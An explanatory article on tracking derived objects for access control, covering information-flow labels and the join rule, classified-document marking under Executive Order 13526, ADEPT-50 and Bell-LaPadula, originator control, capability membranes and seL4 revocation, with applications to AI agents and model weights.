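# Tracking what is derived from protected objects, from classified files to AI model weights

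## What indirect access is and how derivation is recorded

Derivation tracking means recording which objects in a computer system came from which others, so that a restriction on one object can extend to whatever people and programs later make from it. An object can be a file, a database record, a running program or a trained AI model. It is protected if access to it is restricted, and derived if some or all of its content came from another object. Much of the theory dates from the 1970s, when researchers were trying to stop secret files from leaking on shared computers. Database designers and builders of AI systems now use versions of it, because ordinary access control restricts access to an object but not to what is derived from it.

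### A report and four things made from it

A company of four people, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, keeps a restricted report on a planned takeover. Only Ana and Ben are on the report's permission list, which names the users who may open it. Within a week, there are four new objects. Ana saves a copy in a folder that all four share. Ben writes a summary that combines the report with figures from a budget file, and mails it to Ana and Chloe. The company's search service, which runs with administrator rights, builds an index of the report and the staff handbook so that anyone can look up a phrase. Ben also sets up a program that holds the report, finds passages through the index and answers questions from any colleague. A program that holds a protected object and passes requests to it is called a wrapper.

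Dev is not on the report's list. He can still read the copy, search the index and question the program. The computer consults the report's list only when somebody tries to open the report, and each of the other four objects has a list of its own, which its maker chose. A derivation graph supplies the missing connection. Each line below is one arrow and means "came from":

```
copy               -->  report
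summary            -->  report
summary            -->  budget
search index       -->  report
search index       -->  handbook
answering program  -->  report
answering program  -->  search index
```

The graph contains no loops, since nothing can be its own ancestor. If Ben revises the report after reading his summary, the revision has to enter the graph as a new object.

In the terms of Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, Dev has no permission on the report but has authority to read it. Permission is a direct right to use an object. Authority covers everything a user or program can bring about, directly or through others. In their example, Alice may read the password file on a Unix computer and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob the text. Bob's authority depends on both the permissions (Alice may read the file and may talk to Bob) and what Alice does. An administrator can list the permissions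 but cannot in general predict the behaviour, so analysing permissions alone can reliably show that a user lacks authority, but otherwise shows only that the user may have it.

Good security habits can even hide indirect access from an auditor. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal by Karger and Herbert to give a security officer, after an incident, a list of everyone with access to the compromised object. Suppose Alice follows good practice by giving Bob a forwarding program that she can switch off later, instead of the object itself. Bob has permission to use the forwarder, not the object, so the officer's list omits him. Dev would be missing from a list of the report's readers for the same reason.

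Ben's answering program raises a further difficulty because it has to read the report to be useful. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer can give data to somebody else's program and be sure that the data will not reach the program's owner. Lampson observed that a leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike a faulty computation, which produces wrong outputs. The program can leak data plainly by keeping it until the owner calls the program again, writing it to a file the owner can find, or sending a message. It can also leak data less obviously by encoding it in the bill for its work, opening and closing a file in a pattern that the owner's software tests for, or varying its load on the machine so that another program can measure the slowdowns. Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were never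 intended to carry information.

One of his remedies already passes restrictions from one program to another. If a confined program calls a second program that the customer does not trust, the system must confine the second program too. He also proposed that the customer determine in advance what the bill and the covert channels would carry. He conceded that enforcing this could take substantial resources, and that a customer willing to accept some leakage could settle for a limit on its rate.

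### Labels and the join rule

A permission list could protect the report only if Ana and Ben granted access solely to programs that never pass its content on. As Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, point out, access-control mechanisms have no means of identifying such programs. The alternative is to attach a label to every object, stating who may read it or where it may go, and to compute each output's label from the labels of its inputs. This is label propagation. Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, set out the rule in 1976. With ⊕ for the operation that combines labels and → for "may flow to", an output b made from inputs a₁ to aₙ must satisfy

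```
label(a₁) ⊕ label(a₂) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ)  →  label(b)
```

The combined label on the left is the join, or least upper bound, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as every input's label. The output's label must be at least as strict as the join. Denning defended this requirement by arguing that if a system allowed c = a + b but forbade c = a, a user could set b to zero and obtain a anyway. Ben could likewise combine the report with an empty file. A finite set of labels is a lattice if it has a consistent ordering, a join for every pair and a least strict label.

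When labels are sets of permitted readers, a stricter label has fewer readers, and the join of several labels is their intersection. *APPA* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, uses labels of this kind and adds a trust level, which drops to the lowest among the inputs. In the example, the report's readers are Ana and Ben. If the budget's readers are Ben and Chloe, and everybody can read the handbook, the summary's label is {Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Chloe} = {Ben}.

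| Object | Came from | Readers its maker chose | Readers under the join rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | report | all four | Ana, Ben |
| Summary | report, budget | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Ben |
| Search index | report, handbook | all four | Ana, Ben |
| Answering program | report, search index | all four | Ana, Ben |

How the system handles the result depends on whether the output's label can change. If Ana's shared folder has a fixed label that admits all four, the system must refuse to save the copy there. If the copy can take a new label, the system saves it, and Chloe and Dev cannot open the file. Denning noted that the second arrangement leaks information, because someone who sees a file vanish learns something from it, and two users could agree beforehand on what a vanishing file means.

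Checking each step is enough to cover a whole chain, because the "may flow to" relation is transitive. A copy of a copy can never end up with a weaker label than the report's, and no program needs to look back at the history. But every program that reads an object has to respect its label. In January 2026, Copilot Chat, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, was found to be summarising emails labelled confidential. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026), a code error let it pick up items from the Sent and Drafts folders, and Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. Microsoft said, in a statement reported in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. That may well be right, because the mailbox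 permissions held. The labels are a separate control, and they should have kept Copilot out but had no effect.

Labels also miss information that travels without any copying. Suppose a program sends Dev an alert only if the report mentions his department. When no alert arrives, Dev has learned something, although the program wrote nothing that a label could attach to. Denning called this an implicit flow, and used a short program by Fenton to show how it defeats labels that the system updates as it runs. Two values, b and c, start as false with the weakest label, and a is secret:

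```
if a is false, set c to true
if c is false, set b to true
```

If a is true, the first line changes nothing, so c stays false with its weak label and the second line sets b to true. If a is false, c becomes true and takes a's label, and the second line leaves b false. In both cases b ends up equal to the secret but still has the weakest label. One repair Denning describes is to analyse the program beforehand and insert label updates for assignments that might not happen. Her model excludes covert channels.

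### Searching a stored graph

The other way to keep the record is to store the derivation graph and search it when somebody requests access. If Chloe asks for the summary, the system follows the arrows to the report and the budget, finds that the report's list does not include her, and refuses. If the record is complete and the rule is the same, this search gives the same answer as a computed label.

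A label reduces an object's whole history to one value. The copy and the search index both carry {Ana, Ben}, so their labels don't show that one is a full text and the other a list of words with their locations. The graph does show this if its arrows record the kind of operation, and graph queries can then make a decision depend on how an object was derived as well as on its source. An investigator can also use the graph to trace a leaked summary back to every document behind it.

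The difference is clearer with revocation, the withdrawal of access already granted, including access through derived objects. Suppose the company removes Ben from the report's list. If the system checks access with a search that reads the current list, it will refuse his next request for the copy. But the copy's stored label is still {Ana, Ben}, and to correct it the system must find everything made from the report, which requires a graph or something equivalent.

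The graph takes more storage than a label because it grows with every operation, while a label stays about the size of a reader list. A label can also travel with the file to another machine, which can check it locally with one comparison. Searching the graph takes longer as ancestors accumulate, and the machine deciding whether to allow access must be able to reach the graph. The graph also needs protection, since an arrow from a summary to a takeover report reveals that the report exists. Neither method records anything when Ben reads the report on his screen and retypes it at home.

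Designers often combine the two. *APPA* keeps an append-only log of events alongside its labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) is a defence against leaks from AI agents. When an agent writes a summary, it registers the summary as a derived record and gives it the join of its sources' labels.

### Label creep, and how labels come down

The main practical problem with the join rule is label creep, the tendency of propagated labels to become stricter until they block ordinary work. Ben's summary is already an example, because only he may read it. If he loads it into the answering program, the program's label also becomes {Ben}, and Ana can no longer use the program to ask about a report she is entitled to read. Sabelfeld and Myers attribute label creep to implicit flows: once a running program has acted on a secret, relaxing the program's label may leak the secret, so the safe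 course is to let labels only become stricter. They judged that label creep made labels computed at run time too restrictive to be generally useful.

Derivation is harder to track through a language model than through an ordinary program. An analyst can inspect a program's code to see which inputs affect which outputs. A language model takes in all its text as one stream, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that, for now, a system can only assume that the output depends on every input and give it every input's labels. After enough steps, every piece of data carries every label, so the labels can no longer be used to tell data apart.

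Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested how much creep a better layout can avoid when several agents (language models that call software tools) share a task. Without running a language model, they simulated tasks of 20 tool calls divided among five agents, marked some calls as sensitive, and made each agent keep the strictest label it had met. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it. With four sensitive calls per task, sending all messages through a central agent raised that share by about 5 percentage points over an ideal layout, in which agents that needed each other's output had a direct link. Connecting the agents in a ring raised it by about 3 points. Grouping the sensitive calls in particular agents reduced the loss. Adding agents also reduced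 it, though it also created more links to monitor.

Some loss remained even in the ideal layout, in large part because the set-up never allowed a label to be lowered. The percentages are more useful for ranking layouts than for predicting how much a working system would lose. Still, the paper concludes that past a certain point somebody has to lower labels deliberately, and that conclusion seems hard to avoid.

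Declassification is an authorised decision to give a derived object a weaker label than propagation would. For example, the company might let all staff read one sentence of Ben's summary, "no redundancies are planned this year". The sentence then carries the label {Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev}, but its arrows to the report and the budget stay in the graph. *Agent libOS* (2026), a software layer that runs AI agents under explicit permissions, cites earlier work that classifies releases by what information is released, who may release it, where and when. In Agent libOS itself, each approval covers one release of one exact payload by one actor to one destination, and specifies the source versions. The system has no control over the recipient after delivery.

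Designers disagree about whether a language model may decide what is released. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* uses a separate model call, outside the agent's main reasoning, to decide from the relevant protected records and the proposed output. *Agent libOS* lets a semantic classifier block or escalate a release but never approve one. This stricter policy seems safer, because a wrong approval cannot be undone, while a wrong refusal only wastes some work. But it leaves people or fixed rules to handle every release, and creep produces many of them.

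### Models, and what people make from them

A trained AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The model uses them in multiplications and additions that turn an input into an output. A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Eight billion weights at 16 bits each fill a 16-gigabyte file, which anyone with access can copy as they would a report.

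Training changes the weights in small steps. Each step measures the error on some examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

```
new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error
```

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in this process, and every later checkpoint descends from it. Fine-tuning continues the process on new examples after the main training ends, so a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them.

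Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one and keeps a scale factor for each block of weights. The 16-gigabyte file shrinks to a little over 4 gigabytes, and the smaller model behaves similarly. Each number in the new file approximates one in the old file, but hardly any match exactly.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes the behaviour of a base model. In a common design the base model's table of weights W stays fixed, and the adapter supplies two thin tables, B and A, whose product the software adds to it:

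```
adapted weights = W + B × A
```

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Two thin tables of width 16 hold 131,072 in total, less than 1 per cent as many. The adapter file contains none of the base model's numbers, but it is of little use without them. Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same structure, most simply by averaging them number by number, so the merged model has more than one parent.

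Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The trainer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers and adjusts the student until it tends to produce similar ones. The student can also learn from the teacher's output probabilities if they are available, but the text alone is enough. The student can have a different size and structure, and its starting weights need not come from the teacher.

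| Derived object | What its maker needs | What it takes from the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint or fine-tuned model | parent's weights | the numbers, then shifted by training |
| Quantised model | parent's weights | the numbers, rounded |
| Adapter | base model's weights, or a service that trains on them | no numbers in its own file; the base model's when in use |
| Merged model | weights of every parent | a mixture of the parents' numbers |
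| Distilled student | answers from the teacher | outputs only |

A developer that keeps its weights on its own machines and sells answers over the internet has built a wrapper around the weights. Customers have no permission on the weight file, but they have a good deal of authority over what the model produces. Because every request passes through the wrapper, the developer can revoke that authority for future requests by closing the customer's account. Closing the account doesn't affect answers the customer has already saved or a student model trained on them.

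Under the join rule, that student's label must be at least as strict as the labels on the teacher's answers. If the developer has labelled the answers as readable by any customer, the awkward result is that any customer may have the student too. To forbid distillation, the developer would need a label that restricts what a reader may make from an answer, and a way to enforce that restriction on a computer the developer does not control.

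## Classified and originator-controlled documents

In the US system for classified documents, people apply the join rule by hand. Anyone who writes a new document from a classified one must apply the original's restriction to the new document. The rules are based on *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in December 2009 and the government's Information Security Oversight Office publishes. The order sets three levels of classification according to how much disclosure could harm national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

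Original classification is the first decision to protect a piece of information. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with delegated authority can make it. Derivative classification means incorporating, paraphrasing or restating information that is already classified, or generating it in new form, and marking the result to match. Copying alone doesn't count. People who classify derivatively don't need original classification authority, but they must take training at least every two years, with an emphasis on avoiding over-classification.

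Only the official who made the original decision, that official's successor or supervisor, and others with written authority to declassify can weaken a marking. The order encourages other authorised readers to challenge a classification they think improper, but a writer in doubt can always pass a restriction on and can't lift it alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* gives the oversight office's figure for the cost of the whole classification system as $8.8 billion in the 2009 fiscal year, excluding the intelligence agencies.

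### A memo drawn from three sources

The detailed marking rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Markings*. Suppose an analyst, Ruth Lane, writes a memo from three documents:

| Source | Level | Declassify on |
|---|---|---|
| Radar assessment, June 2024 | Secret | 1 June 2034 |
| Study of harbour defences, September 2019 | Confidential | 10 September 2044 |
| Shipping plan, March 2025 | Confidential | 15 March 2028 |

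She adds a sentence of her own about the next meeting, which is unclassified. The finished memo looks like this:

```
SECRET

(S)  The radar cannot detect low-flying aircraft.
(C)  The harbour has no protection against mines.
(C)  The equipment leaves port in April.
(U)  The next meeting is on Tuesday.

Classified By:  Ruth Lane, Analyst, Office of Regional Affairs
Derived From:   Multiple Sources
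Declassify On:  20440910

SECRET

Attached: list of the three sources
```

Each paragraph keeps the level of its source. The memo as a whole takes the highest level of any paragraph and the latest date of any source. Its level therefore comes from the radar assessment and its date from the harbour study, which makes the memo more restricted than any of its sources. The reason for the original classification doesn't carry over, so a reader who wants to dispute a marking has to look for the reason in the source.

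The attached list is a small piece of a derivation graph, with arrows from the memo to its three sources. If a colleague, Sam, later writes a paper from the memo, he cites the memo but not its sources, so an investigator has to follow the chain back one step at a time. Finding what was made from a source is harder. The marking rules don't require Ruth to tell the radar office that she used its assessment, so the office may have no list of the documents made from it. If officials reclassify information that had been declassified, they must notify all known authorised holders, but someone who has seen only Sam's paper may not be on their list.

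Portion marking, which means marking each paragraph with its own classification level, keeps a document's highest level from spreading to everything derived from it. If Sam uses only the sentence about shipping, his paper is Confidential, even though the sentence came from a Secret memo. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency can obtain a temporary waiver from portion marking, but nobody may then use the unmarked document as a source for derivative classification. The order also requires writers to put classified material in a separate addendum, where practicable, if it makes up only a small part of a document.

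Declassification dates are not separated in the same way. Under the regulation, Sam must carry forward the date on the memo, so shipping details that would have become public in 2028 stay classified in his paper until 2044, unless he checks the shipping plan. The regulation requires a remedy only for documents that mix ordinary classified information with nuclear information protected under a separate law. The source list in those documents must give a declassification instruction for each ordinary classified source, so a later writer can find the right date. Requiring the same for every source list would prevent many of these extensions and take little extra work.

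A database is harder to mark because different queries return different records. If the system can work out the correct marking for each result, it must display that marking. Otherwise, the output is marked by default with the highest classification level in the database, and every page carries a warning that nobody may use the output as a source for derivative classification.

These marking rules do not mention trained models. The order defines a document as any recorded information, whatever the medium, which seems broad enough to include a file of weights. A model trained on both Secret and unclassified text resembles a database that can't mark its results, since usually no one can tell which training documents an answer drew on. If an agency followed the database rule, it would mark every answer Secret and bar writers from using the answers as sources. But the analogy is imperfect because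 a model can produce text that appears in none of its training documents.

### Classified documents with unclassified parts

Computing a document's label from the labels of its inputs fails when the inputs reveal a secret only in combination. Suppose three facts are public: a shipyard is hiring divers, a submarine has cancelled a port visit, and the navy has ordered a propeller. Together they may reveal that the submarine is out of service. The join of three unclassified labels is unclassified, but the combined document might do serious damage.

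Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and if it meets the usual standards for classification. The document's cover can then be marked Secret even though every paragraph is marked (U). The document must include instructions on when the paragraphs form a classified compilation and when they do not.

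Denning's rule permits a label stricter than the join, but a computer can work out only the join from the sources' labels. Under the regulation, an original classification authority decides whether to apply a stricter label, and has to notice the connection between the sources to do so. Enforcement is also awkward because each paragraph is harmless alone and a reader could take them out one at a time. To prevent that, a system would need to keep track of what the reader had already seen.

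### The high-water mark in ADEPT-50

In the late 1960s the System Development Corporation built ADEPT-50, a system that let people with different clearances share one computer. Weissman's 1969 paper, *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, describes how it labelled new files without asking the people who wrote them. Each label consisted of one of four levels, including Unclassified, and a set of compartments, which are separate categories for particular projects or subjects. The system had room for 16 compartments.

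When a user logged in, the session received the lower of the user's level and the terminal's level, and only the compartments that both shared. Someone with Top Secret clearance at a Secret terminal therefore had a Secret session and could not open Top Secret files. During the session, the system kept a running record that it updated whenever the user opened a file:

```
level        = higher of (level so far, level of the file)
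compartments = compartments so far ∪ compartments of the file
```

Weissman called this record the high-water mark, after the ring that water leaves in a bathtub. Each new file took the mark as its label. A morning's work might go like this:

| Action | High-water mark | Label on the new file |
|---|---|---|
| Open staff list (Unclassified) | Unclassified | |
| Open budget (Confidential, compartment X) | Confidential, {X} | |
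| Write a note on the budget | Confidential, {X} | Confidential, {X} |
| Open radar file (Secret, compartment Y) | Secret, {X, Y} | |
| Write a lunch rota from the staff list | Secret, {X, Y} | Secret, {X, Y} |

The rota contains nothing secret, but the system can't detect that. Weissman conceded that the method tended to overclassify files created late in a session, but said it rarely underclassified files. He defended it by arguing that most new files are made from existing ones and that techniques for classifying files automatically were often inaccurate.

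Weissman estimated that the controls took about 5 per cent of the development effort and, in normal operation, 1 or 2 per cent of processor time. The system printed the current mark on the user's terminal about every 100 lines, as a reminder and a classification stamp.

In a 1981 survey of security models for the Naval Research Laboratory, Landwehr reported that the Pentagon had ADEPT-50 in several locations but that the Defense Department never certified it for handling several levels at once. He identified a serious gap in the high-water mark, which set the labels of new files but did not change those of existing files. If a user in a Secret session ran a program containing hidden hostile code, the code could copy the radar file into an existing Unclassified file, where anybody could read it.

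Landwehr also thought that overclassification could weaken security. If users routinely have to downgrade harmless files such as the lunch rota, an auditor will find it harder to spot the one downgrade that is a mistake or a deliberate leak. This seems to be the strongest objection to the high-water mark. Each of its errors is safe on its own, but together they create so many exceptions that the people approving them are unlikely to read each one closely.

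### The rule against writing down

The Bell-LaPadula model, which researchers developed in the 1970s, closes the gap that Landwehr found. He summarised it in two rules, though the full model has more:

- No user may read information classified above the user's clearance ("no read up").
- No user may lower the classification of information ("no write down").

Under the second rule, a program that has read the Secret radar file cannot write to any Unclassified file, new or existing. The hostile code can still read the radar file, but it cannot put the contents anywhere an uncleared person could read them. The check works even if the program is malicious and nobody has inspected its code.

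It also blocks harmless work. A user who has opened the radar file can't correct a spelling mistake in the Unclassified staff list from the same session, because the system can't distinguish the correction from a leak. Landwehr observed that formal models generally enforce stricter controls than the paper practice they imitate. He considered it safer to err on the strict side, but warned that the intended users might not accept the resulting system.

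### Originator control

A classification level indicates how much damage disclosure could do, but it doesn't give the author control over who reads the information next. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency that has received classified information from another agency may normally pass it to a third without asking the originating agency. The recipient must have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need for the information. But the originating agency can require its prior authorisation for any further sharing by marking the document as originator-controlled, or ORCON.

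The order applies the requirement to information that originated in an agency, not only to the document that first contained it. On that reading, Ruth still needs the originator's consent before she shares a paragraph in her memo further. In an emergency, an agency head may disclose even this information to someone who isn't normally eligible, to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the country. The agency head must promptly report the disclosure to the originator.

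Around 1990, researchers began to ask how a computer could enforce such a policy. Richard Graubart argued in 1989 that enforcing it would take a third form of access control, beyond owner-set permissions and fixed levels. McCollum, Messing and Notargiacomo (1990) described defence and intelligence requirements that neither of the existing forms could meet, and proposed "owner-retained" control, under which nobody can give others access without the owner's agreement.

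An example from Sandhu and Suri (1992), in *Implementation Considerations for the Typed Access Matrix Model in a Distributed Environment*, shows the difficulty. Tom writes a document and lets Dick read it. Dick must not pass its contents to Harry, either directly or in a copy, unless Tom agrees. Suppose all three have the same clearance:

| Control | Can Dick give Harry access to the original? | Can Dick give Harry a copy? |
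|---|---|---|
| Permissions set by each file's owner | no, only Tom can | yes, because Dick owns the copy |
| Fixed levels | yes, Harry's clearance is enough | yes, the copy has the same level |
| Originator control | only if Tom agrees | only if Tom agrees |

Fixed levels follow the copy, but they can't distinguish Dick from Harry. Adding owner-set permissions doesn't solve this, because Dick can make a copy at the right level and add Harry to its permission list.

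A security administrator could create a separate compartment for Tom's document and admit only Tom and Dick. Labels would then carry the restriction to every copy. But each document with its own set of readers would need another compartment, and ADEPT-50 supported only 16. The administrator would also decide who could enter the compartment, although the policy leaves that decision to Tom.

Sandhu and Suri solve the copying problem by restricting what Dick's software can do while it reads. The system works in three steps:

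1. Tom creates the document, and the system gives him the rights to own, read and write it.
2. Tom gives Dick a right called "confined read". Dick's ordinary programs still can't open the document.
3. Dick uses this right to start a special reading process. The system lets the process read the document but never lets it write to anything or create anything.

Dick can see the text on his screen, but none of his programs can save it to another file. Tom needs two commands to withdraw access. One removes Dick's confined-read right, which stops him from starting new reading processes. The other destroys a process that is already running, which would otherwise keep its own permission to read after Dick has lost his.

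Sandhu and Suri aim to stop hostile code running in Dick's name from passing what he has read to Harry. They assume that Dick himself will not tell Harry. Landwehr had argued that preventing readers from forwarding a document directly creates a significant barrier, even if they can still retype it.

A process that can't write is of little use to an analyst who has to produce a memo. Sandhu and Suri mention that their scheme can be extended to permit copies and extracts, provided that Tom controls those as well. Under that extension, if Ruth's three sources belonged to three agencies that had all reserved control, she would need all three to agree before sending the full memo to a new reader. If one refused, she could cut the paragraph that came from that agency, but she would need a reliable record of where each paragraph came from. *A Model of Owner Controlled, Full-Provenance, Non-Persistent,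 High-Availability Information Sharing* (2017) proposes principles for originator control that support both redaction and data provenance, which is a record of where information came from.

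## Software wrappers and permission trees that can be revoked

Tom could withdraw access with two commands because Dick's software had no way to pass the document on. Most programs constantly pass objects to one another, and the recipients can pass them on again. An owner can still keep the power to withdraw access by wrapping every object that leaves a protected group, or by having the operating system record which permission came from which.

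### Holding a reference is the permission

Software wrappers and revocable permission trees both belong to the object-capability model, in which a program can use an object only through a reference. A reference identifies an object and lets its holder send requests to it. A program that holds the reference has permission to use the object, so there is no separate list of users to check.

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) lists the only four ways a program can get a reference to an object. The program can have the reference from the start, create the object itself, be given the reference by its creator when it is created, or receive it from another program that already has references to both the program and the object. Two groups of objects with no references between them can therefore never become connected, and an auditor can follow references to find everyone who might ever reach the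 takeover report.

This reasoning works only if the programming language blocks every other way for objects to gain access or communicate. C++ and standard Java don't meet this condition, because a C++ program can turn an ordinary number into a reference, and Java objects can communicate through shared variables without holding references to each other. Miller's examples use E, a language designed around the model.

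### A forwarder that leaks

A plain reference gives its holder full access for good. If Ana wants to let Chloe use a project folder for a week, she can give her a revocable forwarder instead, an idea that Miller traces to Redell's work in 1974:

```
make_forwarder(target):
    enabled = true
    forwarder:  on each request,
                if enabled, pass it to target and return the reply
                otherwise refuse
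    switch:     set enabled to false
    return forwarder, switch
```

Ana gives Chloe the forwarder and keeps the switch. Some researchers had argued that capability systems can't revoke access. Miller thinks they went wrong by looking only at permissions, because flipping the switch ends Chloe's authority over the folder without removing any permission.

The forwarder protects only one object. Suppose the folder has a method that opens a document:

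```
report = forwarder.open("takeover report")
Ana turns the switch off
forwarder.open("budget")      refused
report.read()                 still works
```

The forwarder passed on the folder's reply, a direct reference to the report, unchanged. If the report also has a method that returns its folder, Chloe can get a direct reference to the folder too, and Ana's switch no longer restricts her at all. Miller warns that the forwarder is safe only if its owner can rely on the object behind it not to give out direct access to itself.

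### The membrane

A membrane is a wrapper that extends itself to every object passing through it. It wraps objects going out to Chloe and objects coming in from her, and all its wrappers obey one switch. The version below also has a table that pairs each original with its wrapper:

```
enabled = true
table = empty

cross(x):
    if x is plain data:             return x
    if x is a wrapper in table:     return its original
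    if x is an original in table:   return its wrapper
    w = new wrapper for x
    add the pair (x, w) to table
    return w

when the wrapper for x receives a request with arguments:
    if not enabled, refuse
    reply = x.request(cross(each argument))
    return cross(reply)
```

Ana starts by giving Chloe `cross(folder)`, shown below as folder′. The folder and the report are on Ana's side of the boundary. Chloe has her own object, a viewer that displays pages.

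| Action | What crosses | What arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Chloe calls folder′.open("report") | the text "report", going in | the same text |
| The folder returns the report | report, going out | report′, a new wrapper |
| Chloe calls report′.show_on(viewer) | viewer, going in | viewer′, a new wrapper |
| The report calls viewer′.display(report, "Page 1") | report and the text, going out | report′ from the table, and the same text |
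| Chloe calls folder′.contains(report′) | report′, going in | report, from the table |
| Ana sets enabled to false | nothing | folder′, report′ and viewer′ all refuse requests |

The fourth row shows why the membrane must wrap incoming objects. If Chloe's viewer had gone in unwrapped, the report would have passed the viewer a direct reference to itself. According to Miller, a membrane can keep two sides apart even when both try to stay connected.

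The fifth row depends on the table. Without the table, the folder would receive a wrapper around report′, which would not match its own report, and it would return "no". Miller published a simplified membrane that has no table and makes a new wrapper at every crossing. He said it had the necessary security properties but was not yet efficient enough for practical use. Membranes in JavaScript add the table so that programs can compare objects normally on either side.

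If Chloe passes report′ to Dev, Ana's switch cuts him off too, even if Ana has never heard of him. She doesn't need to find everyone who received something. But she can't cut off Dev alone, and the membrane doesn't give her a list of the people who hold its wrappers.

### The permission tree in seL4

A membrane is code that a programmer writes around particular objects. The seL4 kernel, the small core of an operating system, provides revocation for separate programs on the same computer. In seL4, a capability is a reference together with a set of rights, such as reading or writing. The kernel stores each program's capabilities in tables that only the kernel can change, and a program refers to a capability by its position in a table.

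The *seL4 Reference Manual* (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026) describes two operations that make a new capability from an existing one. Copying duplicates the capability, while minting can also remove rights or add a badge, a number that lets a server tell its clients apart. If a program asks for more rights than the original has, the kernel silently reduces the request. The kernel records the new capabilities in a capability derivation tree.

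Suppose Ana's program creates a page of memory, puts the report in it and mints a read-only capability for Ben's program. Ben's program then makes a copy for Chloe's:

```
memory region                       Ana's program
└── page: read and write            Ana's program
    ├── page: read                  Ben's program
    └── page: read                  Chloe's program
```

If Ana's program revokes its capability for the page, the kernel deletes the two below it, wherever Ben's and Chloe's programs have stored them, and leaves Ana's in place. If the program revokes the memory region instead, the kernel deletes all three page capabilities. Since nothing then refers to the page, the kernel destroys it and clears the region before reusing it for new objects.

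For most kinds of object, seL4 allows only one level of copies below the original, and further copies become siblings. Chloe's capability is therefore next to Ben's in the tree, although it came from his. As Jones pointed out in *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities?*, a message to the seL4 developers, this means Ben's program can't revoke the access it gave to Chloe's. An earlier design allowed up to 128 levels, which would have put her capability under his.

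Gacek (2017) reported in *Deriving and Revoking IRQControl caps* that the limit prevented his team from handing out control of one device interrupt, a signal from hardware, and withdrawing it later, because that capability was already a derived one. Gernot Heiser, another participant on the list, had objected in 2015 that a fixed depth also stops programmers from inserting a wrapper invisibly, since only an original can have copies below it.

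There are two exceptions. Copies of a capability for unused memory always become children, so those branches can go deeper. Message channels get one extra level through badges. A server can keep a badged capability for each client, give the client a copy, and later revoke that client's copies without affecting anyone else.

Revocation can also stop partway if it destroys the program thread carrying it out or deletes the storage that holds the capability at the top of the branch. A designer therefore has to keep both outside that branch.

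### What has been proved, and what broke

The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code, according to the project's *Intro Doc*. Its developers have proved that the code follows a formal specification, using Isabelle/HOL, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof. *CSpace A*, a part of the specification, covers the transfer, revocation and deletion of capabilities, and the proof rules out a large class of coding errors in these operations. But a correct kernel will still carry out a bad policy, such as giving Chloe a capability she shouldn't have, and wrappers built on top of it can have their own faults.

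Murray, in *Analysing Object-Capability Security*, looked for such faults with a model checker, a program that explores every state a small system can reach. His outside objects could send anything they held to anything they could reach. He tested each pattern in a language that runs one object at a time and in an operating system that runs many processes at once. The basic membrane kept the two sides apart in both settings, but the switch on the revocable membrane failed in the operating system:

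1. Chloe's request reaches the wrapper.
2. The wrapper reads the switch, which is on.
3. Ana turns the switch off and receives confirmation.
4. The wrapper forwards Chloe's request.

In the single-threaded language, nothing can happen between the second and fourth steps. In a system without that guarantee, the gap may last only a moment, but a single late request could still retrieve the whole report.

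Stefan and Mitchell, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, found the same flaw with a different model checker and reproduced it in E with three separate processes. Their repair puts the switch and the forwarding step in one object that handles one message at a time, so Ana's message can't arrive between the check and its use. The checker explored 13,720,000 states of the repaired design without finding a violation. They found that even with this repair, Chloe may be able to delay Ana's message by flooding the network with requests. Preventing this requires Ana's own program to do the forwarding.

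Both studies also found a flaw in sealing, a way to send a reference through someone who should not be able to use it. A sealer puts the reference in a box, and only the matching unsealer can take it out. In the version they tested, the unsealer empties a shared slot, tells the box to put its contents there, and then reads the slot. An attacker can give the unsealer a fake box that leaves the slot empty. If someone else opens the real box before the unsealer reads the slot, the attacker gets the real contents. Stefan and Mitchell's repair makes each box write its own identity beside its contents, so that the unsealer can check that the contents came from the box it was given.

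Model checking covers only the small systems that the researchers describe. Both studies used a fixed handful of objects and did not model the creation of new ones directly. Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017), in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, avoided this limit with general proofs checked in Coq, another proof-checking program. They covered forwarders, membranes and sealing in a small language with concurrent threads. Their main result is that if verified code shares only values from which nobody can extract a direct reference to its private state, nothing untrusted code does with those values can make the verified code's stated conditions false.

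Their forwarder uses a lock to prevent the race that Murray found. A request holds the lock from the check until the reply, and the switch needs the same lock. Once the switch has confirmed that access is off, no earlier request can still be running. However, Ana has to wait for any request in progress, and one that never finishes would block her indefinitely.

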